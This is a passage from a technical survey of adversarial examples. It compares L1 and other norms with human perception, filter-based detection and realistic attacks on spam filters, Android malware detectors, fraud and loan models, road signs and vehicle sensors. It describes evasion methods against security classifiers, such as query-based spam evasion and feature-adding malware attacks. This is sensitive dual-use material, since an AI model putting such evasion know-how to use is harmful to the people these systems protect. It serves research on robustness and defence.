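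Duhme and colleagues also retrained their networks on attacks with values of $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks with $p$ near 1 then had to change almost the whole image to have the same relative effect on accuracy. They conclude that this training protects especially well against sparse attacks. In the networks that Shirian and colleagues tested after L-infinity training, L1-APGD instead relied more on large changes. In both cases, training seems to have pushed successful attacks away from the kind of change used in training. Attacks on retrained networks also need a larger budget to cause the same relative drop in accuracy, and a larger budget by itself forces an attack to change more pixels once the most useful ones reach the end of their range.

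## Which changes people and filters notice in images

Perturbations of equal L1 size are often not equally visible. In one experiment, viewers noticed 96 scattered dots at less than 1% of the L1 size at which they noticed an FGSM perturbation. Among simple image filters, smoothing erases isolated large changes, and reducing the number of colours can erase small ones.

Some experiments with viewers test whether people notice that an image has changed, which matters if someone might compare it with the original. Others test whether people still recognise what the image shows, which they may do even when the changes are obvious.

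### The size at which viewers notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change must be for people to just notice it. They recruited 68 people online and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 features. Each press of a key made a perturbation slightly stronger, and participants stopped when the photograph looked different from the original, which they could check at any time. The researchers tried ten patterns on each photograph, including an FGSM perturbation, solid boxes and scattered dots. They kept the results of the 42 people who passed four attention checks, in which an image suddenly became very noisy.

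The table compares two of the patterns on the panda. The dots changed all three colour values of 96 random pixels. The L1 sizes are the reported medians, on the 0-to-255 scale. The other sizes were calculated here from those medians, assuming that FGSM changed every feature by the same amount.

| Size when just noticeable | FGSM | Scattered dots | FGSM divided by dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 268,203 | 288 | 931 |
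| Change to each feature | 4.0 | 31 | 0.13 |
| L1 size | 1,068,581 | 8,928 | 120 |
| L2 size | 2,063 | 526 | 3.9 |
| p-norm with $p = 3$ | 257 | 205 | 1.3 |

A norm that matched what people see would give a ratio close to 1. The L1 norm is far off because it is the same for 31 changes of one step as for one change of 31 steps, while viewers are much more sensitive to the single large change. The L-infinity norm is off in the other direction because it doesn't depend on how many features changed. Across all ten patterns, Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm came closest to viewers' judgements, although it still varied considerably.

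On the 0-to-1 scale, the dots became noticeable at an L1 size of about 35. The usual L1 budget for ImageNet is 255, about seven times as much, for a somewhat smaller image, so it allows obvious changes. It also allows changes nobody could see, because spreading it evenly would change each feature by less than half an 8-bit step.

Very sparse changes can still go unnoticed. Many participants never noticed a change to a single colour value, even when that value shifted by 128, half the full range.

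The participants watched each change grow and could check the original, so they were probably more sensitive to changes than someone who sees only the finished image. The dots were also in random positions, whereas a sparse attack targets pixels that influence the classifier. If those pixels lie on the main object, viewers may notice them sooner.

### Evidence in favour of the L1 norm

L1 may at least be a better guide to visibility than the peak change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that the visible size of a perturbation depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change, which would favour the L1 or L2 norm over L-infinity.

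Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, compared two attacks on ImageNet photographs, FGSM and an optimisation method that put most of its changes on the main object. After looking through a few hundred examples, they judged that both perturbations became slightly visible at a mean L1 size of about 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. At that point, the peak changes were about 15 for FGSM and 100 for the other attack.

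Luo and colleagues describe these thresholds as rough estimates, and they did not test other viewers. Their more concentrated perturbation peaked at about 7 times its mean, far less than the dots on the panda, which peaked at 931 times theirs. The L1 norm may therefore be a reasonable guide when both perturbations cover much of the image, but a poor one when one of them changes only a few hundred features.

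The L1 norm also did fairly well in an experiment by Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. For each of ten traffic signs and other small photographs, they showed 20 people the original beside up to 20 altered versions and asked them to pick the five closest to it. On average, 0.73 of a participant's five choices differed from the group's, compared with 1.18 of the five versions with the smallest L1 size. If five were picked at random from 20 versions, an average of 3.75 would differ.

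The altered versions of each image all came from the same search, so their changes probably differed more in strength than in type. Using a norm to rank such versions is easier than using one to compare scattered dots with faint noise.

### A high peak with little visible distortion

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, used the L1 norm to argue against judging attacks by their largest change to any pixel. A public competition had invited attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and allowed no larger changes. Sharma and Chen dropped this limit, computed perturbations on three undefended networks, and tested whether those perturbations also fooled the defended one.

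The table shows their results for PGD, which limits the largest single change, and EAD, which penalises the L1 size of the changes. The confidence setting is the margin by which EAD requires the wrong class to lead on the undefended networks.

| Attack | Success on the defended network | L1 size | L2 size | Peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
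| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

At a peak of 0.8, noise covered the PGD images, while the EAD images looked much closer to the originals. Sharma and Chen saw obvious noise in the PGD images even at a peak of 0.3, where the attack seldom worked.

This is good evidence that the peak is a poor measure of visible distortion, but weaker evidence that L1 is a good one, because EAD's perturbations also had a much smaller L2 size and either norm could explain the difference. EAD at confidence 10 also fooled the defended network less than half as often as PGD, but at nearly equal success rates its L1 size was still only about a fifth of PGD's. Sharma and Chen judged the images themselves, without running a viewer study.

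### When sparse changes are easier to see

A smooth background can reverse this result. Suppose an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a uniform mid-grey, and an attack has an L1 budget of 10. Turning 20 scattered pixels white uses the whole budget and leaves 20 obvious specks. Spreading the budget equally over all 784 pixels raises each by about 0.013, or three 8-bit steps, which makes the image slightly lighter but still uniform. A sparse attack using half the budget would still leave ten visible specks.

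The same 20 specks would be much harder to find on a photograph of gravel, because neighbouring pixels there already differ a lot. Croce and Hein's capped sparse attack therefore changes pixels only where the image already varies.

Digit images have large areas of plain black, so an attack that brightens pixels there leaves visible specks. Papernot and colleagues remark that JSMA's changes seemed harder to see when the attack darkened pixels instead. Darkening can only remove parts of the digit's strokes, because the background is already black.

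### Whether viewers still recognise the image

People can often recognise an image despite visible changes. Papernot and colleagues tested this for JSMA by showing altered and unaltered digits to 349 people recruited online and asking whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The participants read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They read 90% correctly when JSMA had turned up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784) white, and 71% when it had turned more than that white.

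The 14.29% figure is imprecise because the researchers sorted the images into five groups by the share of pixels changed, and the last group ran from 14.29% to 100%. The survey therefore shows that most digits stay readable with up to 112 changed pixels, but not how many more changes it takes before people start to misread them. When JSMA changed each pixel by 0.7 or less, participants did about as well as on the originals.

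Papernot and colleagues asked survey participants which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered. The survey therefore did not test the researchers' conclusion that people could not perceive the changes.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) used a similar test to show that people may not recognise an altered image even when the change has a small norm. The 399 participants were divided among three studies, one for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. In each study, one group saw unaltered images, another saw attacks meant to fool only the classifier, and a third saw attacks meant to fool people too. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each.

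For the L0 study, one of the researchers edited digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible until the digit looked like a different one and the classifier got it wrong. For the other two norms, the researchers used an algorithm that raised or lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and the altered image. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. The table shows how often participants chose the right label.

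| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity size of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The study did not test the L1 norm, but the digit results apply to it too. The hand-made edits changed about 35 pixels on average and JSMA changed about 38, so their average L1 sizes were at most about 35 and 38. People read almost all of JSMA's digits correctly and almost none of the hand-edited ones, although the two kinds of change were probably similar in L1 size.

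The CIFAR-10 L2 size of 6 is 12 times the limit researchers now usually set, and the L-infinity size of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

Real images of different digits can also be close in L1 distance. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example of a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 19.9 apart, so a change of about 20 can be enough to turn a 7 into a 9. A noisy copy of a digit can be farther than that from the original and still clearly show the same digit. Most digits stay readable with more than 100 white specks added.

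### What pixel norms leave out

Like the L1 size, the other usual norms do not depend on which pixels change or whether their values rise or fall. They also do not depend on the original image, so the same change in pixel values has the same norm whether it makes a speck on a clear sky or on gravel.

Raising every pixel by 0.05 makes an image slightly brighter. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.05 in a chessboard pattern adds a fine grain. The two perturbations have the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes.

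Sen and colleagues tested whether such differences matter to viewers. They compared patterns that changed the same number of features by the same amount, so at each step the patterns were the same size under every p-norm. If any p-norm matched human perception, people would notice both patterns at the same step.

The position of the changed pixels affected how easily viewers noticed them in the cat photograph. One pattern changed the red value of 288 random pixels, and viewers noticed it at a median change of 62 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. When the 288 pixels were around the cat's eyes, viewers noticed the change at a median of 37 steps.

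Visibility also depended on which colour values changed. Two patterns on the panda image each changed 288 features. Viewers noticed the one that changed only the red value of 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 steps, and the one that changed all three colour values of 96 pixels at a median of 31.

A pattern that covered more of the image was sometimes harder to see. Viewers noticed a square covering about a ninth of the panda photograph at a median change of 6 steps, but they noticed a change to the whole photograph only at a median of 9.5 steps, when its L1 size was about 14 times that of the square. Unlike the change to the whole photograph, the square had edges within the image, and Sen and colleagues suggest that these stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

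Smoothness may also explain a case that Salamati and colleagues describe. A perturbation with a mean L1 size of 4% made a stop sign look fuzzy, and a classifier mistook it for a "no entry" sign. Darkening the red, green or blue values of the whole image by a constant factor also fooled the classifier, without adding noise to individual pixels.

A change with a very large norm can also make little visible difference. Sharif and colleagues give examples of CIFAR-10 images that still look much the same after a small shift or rotation, although their L2 distance from the originals is at least 15.83. Since no feature can change by more than 1, the L1 size is at least the square of the L2 distance, or about 250, which is more than 20 times the usual L1 budget.

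Despite these problems, pixel norms are the standard choice. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception.

### Measures that compare whole images

Sen and colleagues also tested three more elaborate measures, which were the distance between the two images' distributions of pixel values, the distance between the images in the last hidden layer of a neural network, and SSIM. None was consistent with viewers' judgements. In the macaw image, for example, people noticed scattered red dots at a median network distance of 1.8, but a PGD perturbation at 13.6.

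Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can overestimate or underestimate how similar two images are. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89 out of 1, while a horse and a slightly moved copy scored only 0.36.

Newer studies often use the learned measures LPIPS and DISTS. Both fell when Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each feature, which agrees with the finding that viewers notice scattered large changes sooner.

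### How filters treat large and small changes

Filters, an early defence against adversarial examples, affect sparse and dense perturbations very differently. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested filters that simplify an image before classification, including median smoothing and reduced colour depth.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. Suppose an attack changes a pixel from 0.2 to 1.0, and the eight pixels around it are 0.2 or 0.3. The median of the nine values is 0.2 or 0.3, so the bright speck disappears. Averaging would leave a fainter speck, spread over the pixel and its neighbours.

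The filter's effect depends on where the changes are, even when their L1 size is the same. A filter with a window of 3 by 3 pixels removes nine white pixels scattered over a dark background. If the nine pixels form a solid square, the filter removes only the four corners and leaves a cross of five white pixels.

Reducing colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With one bit per pixel, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every higher value becomes 1. This suits digit images, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The rounding restores a black pixel that an attack has raised by 0.3, but not one that the attack has turned white.

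The effect on colour photographs is more mixed. With four bits, each colour value can take 16 levels, about 0.067 apart. If an attack raises a value from 0.58 to 0.61, both round to 0.60 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 0.61 to 0.64, they round to 0.60 and 0.67, so the change more than doubles. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, these effects cancel out on average, so rounding makes a dense perturbation sparser without reducing its expected L1 size.

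The table shows the share of altered images that the classifier labeled correctly with and without each filter. The targeted attacks used the next class in the list as the target. Carlini and Wagner's attacks come in several versions, each designed to keep a different norm small.

| Attack | Digits, no filter | Digits, 1-bit | Digits, 3×3 median | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, 4-bit | CIFAR-10, 2×2 median |
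|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (dense) | 54% | 92% | 59% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity (dense) | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% | 69% | 84% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 (sparse) | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 7% | 88% |
| JSMA (sparse) | 27% | 50% | 82% | 0% | 23% | 84% |
| Unaltered images | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% |

On digits, reducing colour to one bit worked best against dense attacks, while median smoothing worked best against sparse ones. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing did better against all four attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by more than 5 percentage points.

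### Detecting attacks with filters

Xu and colleagues did not recommend a single filter as a defence. An attacker who knows about the one-bit filter can make an image entirely of pixels at 0.49 and 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black and white picture the attacker wants.

Xu and colleagues instead used filters to detect attacks. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and on filtered versions, then adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each filter. If filtering changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector flags the image if the highest score from any filter exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged no more than 5% of the genuine images used to choose it.

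The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the best combination of filters detected. Iterative FGSM takes several small steps.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Iterative FGSM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 91% | 98% | 98% |
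| JSMA | 100% | 84% | not tested |
| All attacks tested | 98% | 85% | 86% |

These rates are mainly of historical interest, since later work found limits to this defence. The attacks in the table were not designed to evade the filters, and each rate is based on only about 50 images.

The L1 size was a poor guide to which attacks the detector caught. On CIFAR-10, FGSM changed nearly every feature by about 0.016, for a total L1 size of about 48. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 1.9% of the pixels with an average L2 size of 2.1, which implies an L1 size of roughly 16 at most. The detector caught 98% of the L0 attack's changes but only 21% of FGSM's, although FGSM's were at least three times as large in L1 size.

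## Which changes are possible outside digital images

In a digital image, every feature is a brightness value, and an attacker can change any of them by any amount within the valid range. Few other applications allow this. A spammer can add a word to an email but not a fraction of one, a loan applicant can alter only some fields on a form, and a sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and in different light. A test is realistic only if its attack makes changes that a real attacker could make, so the application often determines whether to test with few large changes or many small ones.

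### Spam filters and the cost of each change

Nine years before the fast gradient sign method, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured attacks on spam filters by what they cost the attacker. They start from $x^a$, the message that the spammer would most like to send. The cost of sending an altered message $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. This is the L1 size of the change, with each feature's change multiplied by a weight. If every weight is 1, it is the ordinary L1 size. In Lowd and Meek's example, removing the product's name from a sales pitch hurts the spammer more than removing most other words, so the name has a larger weight.

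Weights solve the problem that features are measured in different units. In the earlier example of a bank's model, raising an applicant's income by $500 had an L1 size of 500 if the bank recorded income in dollars, but 0.5 if it used thousands of dollars. Suppose the change costs the attacker $100. The weight is then 0.2 per dollar or 200 per thousand dollars, and the cost is $100 either way. If the attacker can't change a feature, its weight is infinite.

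Many studies rescale every field to run from 0 to 1 and then use the plain L1 size, which gives every field equal weight. This treats changing income across its full range as exactly as hard as changing age across its full range, which is unlikely to be true for any real attacker.

Weighting the changes can also alter which feature an attacker should use. Lowd and Meek show that, for a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the successful attack with the smallest weighted L1 size changes only the feature with the highest $|w_i|/a_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight in the model and $a_i$ is the weight on changes to it. In the earlier five-feature model, with model weights of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the score has to rise by 2. If every $a_i$ is 1, the smallest attack changes the first feature by 0.5. If $a_1$ is 10 instead, that attack has a weighted size of 5, while changing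 the second feature by 1 has a weighted size of only 1.

Words in an email are either present or absent, so the attacker can't make an arbitrarily large change to one influential word and usually has to change several. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who sees only a linear filter's classifications can find a message that gets past it with at most twice the minimum total change, if every word change counts equally. The number of test messages required grows only moderately with the number of features.

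Lowd and Meek tested their attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, but the simulated attacker could change only English words from a list. The median successful attack changed 23 to 34 words for the naive Bayes filter, depending on the list, and 10 to 12 for the maximum entropy filter. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words that Lowd and Meek calculated.

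They attribute the difference to the filters' weights. The maximum entropy filter had more words with large weights, so fewer changes were enough.

These medians leave out the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a word that affected the verdict. Median query counts for the successful attacks ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate email, which is probably stricter than most users would accept.

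### Malware detectors with yes-or-no features

Some malware detectors describe an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. Each feature is 0 or 1, so every change has a size of exactly 1. An attack that changes $k$ features then has

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \|\delta\|_1 = k, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{k}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1$$

When each feature is either 0 or 1, the L1 size of an attack is the number of features it changes. The largest change to any feature is 1 whether the attack changes one feature or a thousand, so it doesn't reflect the size of the attack. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* that this makes the L-infinity norm unsuitable, and they use the L1 norm instead.

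Dense attacks with small changes aren't possible when each app feature must be 0 or 1. If FGSM moved every feature by 0.1, the result would not describe any app, and rounding to 0 or 1 would restore the original. Changes above 0.5 would survive rounding, but an attack allowed to make them could flip up to half a million features at once.

Grosse and colleagues therefore adapted the saliency map attack, JSMA. Their version changes one feature at a time and recalculates the gradient after each change. Recalculating matters more here than for images, because a change from 0 to 1 is a large step and the gradient may predict its effect poorly. The attack could only add features, up to a limit of 20, and only ones that would not interfere with what the app does. The average app in their data had 48 features and the average malicious app 62, so an altered app still had a fairly ordinary number.

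The DREBIN dataset contained 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 possible features. Grosse and colleagues trained networks of many shapes and measured how much of the malware each network had detected was misclassified after the attack. They report rates from 35% to 84% in their table but give the lowest as 50% in the text. The attacks added an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features per app, depending on the network, which is at most about 0.003% of the possible features.

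The misclassification rate also depends on what share of the model's features the attacker can change. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network only on the features the attack could change, the rate rose as high as 99%, compared with about 62% for a network that used all the features.

No norm can guarantee that the altered program still works. *HashTran-DNN* (2018), another study of Android malware, also limits the number of changed features, but it separately ran 496 altered samples in an isolated test environment to check whether they were still malware. Without such a check, a success rate may include programs that no longer do anything harmful.

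### Prices for the fields of a financial record

Financial and medical records mix numbers, such as income, with categories, such as marital status. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that "imperceptible" means little for such data. It is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is perceptible, and a fraudster may not care. Money limits the fraudster, so Kireev and colleagues add up the dollar cost of changing each field.

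One of their tests used about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. They assumed that an attacker could change three fields: the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20, and the payment card type for $20. On average across three kinds of model, the attack succeeded on 45% of transactions with a budget of $10 and 57% with a budget of $30.

A $10 budget covers changes to the first two fields but not the card, while $30 covers all three. Changing only the two cheapest fields was therefore enough for about four-fifths of the attack's success at $30. An L0 limit would not reflect the difference in price, because it counts a new card and a new email domain as one change each.

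These averages combine three models whose results differed widely. Attacks succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often against logistic regression than against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the three, classifying only 62% of transactions correctly.

A fixed budget also does not account for how much the attacker could gain. Someone might spend $20 to get a $2,000 transaction accepted, but not a $15 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore also set a separate budget for each record, equal to the gain from a successful attack minus the smallest profit the attacker would accept. In the card test, successful attacks on TabNet made an average profit of $125.

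The costs are hypothetical, and a defender will rarely know the real ones. Kireev and colleagues argue that a cautious lower estimate is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The estimate still has to be reasonable, since in their experiments a model trained against a $10 budget gave little protection against an attacker with $1,000.

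### Turning prices into a weighted L1 budget

Models usually store a categorical field as several numbers, one for each possible value. A field with four possible values might be stored as (0, 1, 0, 0), and switching to the third value gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Two numbers change by 1 each, so the L1 size is 2, although the attacker made only one change. Kireev and colleagues halve the L1 size of the encoded field and multiply it by the price of the cheapest permitted change. If that price is $2, the switch costs 1 × $2 = $2.

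For numeric fields, they allow one price for an increase and another for a decrease. If the price is not proportional to the change, the field needs a different scale. In their loan example, they assume that each payment of $10,000 halves the gap between an applicant's credit score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Replacing the score $x$ with $\log_2(1-x)$ gives both changes a size of 1, so a constant weight of $10,000 gives the right price.

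An attack can then use a weighted version of the L1 projection. The ordinary projection shrinks every change by the same amount $\lambda$. The weighted one shrinks each change by $\lambda$ times its price:

$$\delta_i \;\to\; \text{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - a_i\lambda,\; 0)$$

Suppose an attack would change two fields by 3 each, the fields have weights of 1 and 2 per unit of change, and the weighted total can be at most 4. The original changes total $3 + 6 = 9$. With $\lambda = 1$, they shrink to 2 and 1, for a total of $2 + 2 = 4$. The second change shrinks by twice as much as the first because its weight is twice as large.

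The projection can produce half a category, which no real record contains. Kireev and colleagues use it for training, where speed matters, but for testing they prefer to search through complete records. At each step, the search changes the field that raises the model's score most per dollar. This rule is the discrete counterpart of Lowd and Meek's ratio of influence to cost.

On TabNet, the search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a weighted L1 gradient attack, and its solutions cost 3% more than the true minimum on average. Across all three models, the median attack achieved the minimum cost, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. A tester who needs the minimum for a particular record therefore needs a slower, exhaustive search.

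Sometimes the simplest defence is to ignore every field that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses this way. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For card fraud it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for predicting loan repayment from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% of random guessing. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an attacker could change 28 of the loan model's 33 fields.

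### Fixed, impossible and linked values

Kireev and colleagues kept their experiments simple by avoiding fields that depend on one another, but real records have many such fields. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three restrictions that distance measures don't capture. Some fields should never change, such as a person's race. Some values are impossible, such as an age of 200. Linked fields, such as age and age group, have to change together.

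An attack designed for images can break several of these rules at once. He et al. applied DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an input towards the nearest estimated class boundary, to a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In one record, the attack changed the defendant's age from 80 to 18, the number of prior offences from 0 to 38 and the race from Caucasian to Native American, but left the age group at "Greater than 45". The prediction changed, but a simple consistency check would reject the record because an 18-year-old can't be in that age group.

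When DeepFool altered 6,513 census records to try to fool a neural network, it wrongly changed the person's race in 10% of them, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. FGSM and two other attacks left these fields unchanged, but only because the data stored each category as a list of numbers in which the largest marks the category. If an attack can change each number in (0, 1, 0, 0) by at most 0.3, the second number remains the largest, so the category stays the same.

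This storage method also affects how sparse an attack looks. The table shows the average number of fields the attacks changed in each dataset. The ranges cover several attacks and three kinds of model, but leave out one combination that rarely succeeded.

| Records | Fields | Numeric fields | Fields changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 12 | 4 | 3.1 to 4.7 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 11 | 4 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
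| Credit (German) | 20 | 5 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8 | 7.4 to 8.0 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 30 | 29.8 to 30.0 |

The attacks changed nearly every numeric field and few of the categories in both datasets, although they seem sparse on the census data and dense on the breast cancer data. An attacker who can alter only two or three measurements in a medical record could not make any of the breast cancer perturbations.

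Counting fields also hides large differences in the size of the changes. On the breast cancer data, FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack both changed almost all 30 fields of the records given to a logistic regression model. He and colleagues also used a measure they call sensitivity, which divides each change by the field's standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

This is a weighted L1 size with weights of $1/\sigma_i$. FGSM scored 1.99 and Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.38, so FGSM's changes were about five times as large by this measure.

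These weights put fields in comparable units, but they measure how unusual a change looks, not what it costs the attacker. A field that varies little from person to person may still be easy to misreport, and one that varies a lot may be hard to fake. Weights based on spread are better when the attacker is limited mainly by a reviewer who looks for odd values, and weights based on prices are better when the main limit is the attacker's budget.

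### How many fields standard attacks change

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to eleven datasets and four kinds of model. On datasets that contain only numbers, FGSM and its multi-step versions BIM and PGD mostly changed 80% to 100% of the fields. DeepFool typically changed 17% to 80%. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 0% to 74% on most datasets, and only 5% to 28% on particle physics data with 50 fields. However, it sometimes succeeded hardly more often than random noise, so its lowest figures are not necessarily a strength.

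On records with categories, PGD was the only attack that regularly altered the encoded categories in every model, changing about half of the numbers that store them. PGD's random starting point is a simpler explanation for this than the benchmark's, which is that PGD's projection helps it move through categories. Most of these numbers are 0, and a random shift is equally likely to raise or lower them. Clipping then cancels the downward shifts, so about half of the numbers stay changed. Most of the changed numbers would be fractions that don't correspond to any category.

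The benchmark also tested whether altered records were statistical outliers, using a distance that accounts for how fields normally vary together. In the reoffending data, every record altered by FGSM, BIM or PGD was an outlier, compared with 22% to 51% for DeepFool and 6% to 9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Small changes to every field can therefore stand out in a table, because they break the usual relationships between fields.

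None of the five attacks limits the L1 size of its changes or lets the user weight each field by how hard it is to change. The benchmark shows how image attacks behave on records, but its success rates are little help in predicting how often an attacker who can change only three particular fields would succeed.

### Stickers and other changes to physical objects

An attacker who wants to mislead a camera usually has no access to the pixels. They can alter the object in front of the camera, but not the background, the light or the distance. A sticker can change a small part of the object completely. A faint pattern over the whole object is harder to use, because printers reproduce colours imperfectly and cameras add noise and blur.

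Faint changes can survive printing and photography. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) photographed printed adversarial images and found that many still fooled a classifier. FGSM's changes survived more often than those of multi-step attacks, which the researchers attribute to the subtler patterns of the multi-step changes. An attack that is more effective on digital files can therefore be less effective once the images are printed and photographed.

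In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) first computed a perturbation for a whole road sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrated the changes in the regions that affected the classifier most. They then confined the perturbation to those regions and optimised it again with an L2 penalty. When they put the resulting black and white stickers on a stop sign, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

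In this work, the L1 norm helped to find sensitive regions, but it would be a poor way to set the budget because it changes with the camera's distance. Suppose a sticker covers a tenth of a sign that takes up 10,000 pixels in a photograph, so it changes 1,000 pixels. From twice as far away, the sign takes up about 2,500 pixels and the sticker about 250, so the L1 size falls by about three-quarters although the sticker is the same. The sticker covers the same share of the sign's surface at any distance.

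An ordinary sparse attack isn't a good substitute for a sticker either. JSMA can pick 250 pixels scattered over the sign and the background, while a sticker changes 250 neighbouring pixels. The two changes can have the same L0 and L1 sizes, but only the sticker is physically possible. A realistic test first fixes the area that the attack may change, limits it to printable colours, and measures success over many distances, angles and lighting conditions.

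Kireev and colleagues suggest their approach could extend to traffic signs, since confusing one pair of signs may be far more dangerous than confusing another.

### Sensor readings sent to a controller

A controller may receive only a few numbers, each from a different sensor. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems of Extended Range Electric Delivery Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies an electric van with a small engine that recharges the battery on long trips. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning regularly adjusts the expected length of the trip. If the expected length is too high, the engine burns fuel unnecessarily, and if it is too low, the battery may run down before the van gets back.

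The network receives seven numbers, all scaled to between 0 and 1: the time and distance travelled, the battery charge, the fuel used, two GPS coordinates and the current setting. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could alter these numbers between the van and the network, and tested the same three one-step attacks as in the Atari experiments. The table gives the attacks' budgets in general and for $\epsilon = 0.05$.

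| Version | Change | Size at $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (FGSM) | every number by $\epsilon$ | seven changes of 0.05 |
| L2 | in proportion to the gradient, with an L2 size of $\epsilon\sqrt{7}$ | L2 size of 0.13 |
| L1 | the most influential number by $7\epsilon$ | one change of 0.35 |

The changes made by FGSM and the L1 version have the same L1 size, 0.35 in this example. Over 52 recorded delivery trips, all three attacks lowered the controller's average score more than random noise did. The L1 version, which concentrates the change, lowered it the most in most cases, as the linear account predicts.

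The attacks had practical consequences for individual trips. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the L2 version with $\epsilon = 0.05$ made the van burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.02$ made the network lower the expected distance when it should have raised it. Wang and colleagues caution that some trips did not suffer, so the averages don't describe every trip.

They also note that the L1 version is much easier to detect, because it puts its whole budget into one number. If the battery charge runs from 0% to 100%, a change of 0.35 is a jump of 35 percentage points between two readings, which no van could produce in normal driving. A limit on how fast each reading may change would catch it. The published formula also has no step to keep the result within the number's range, and once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/7, the single change is larger than that entire range.

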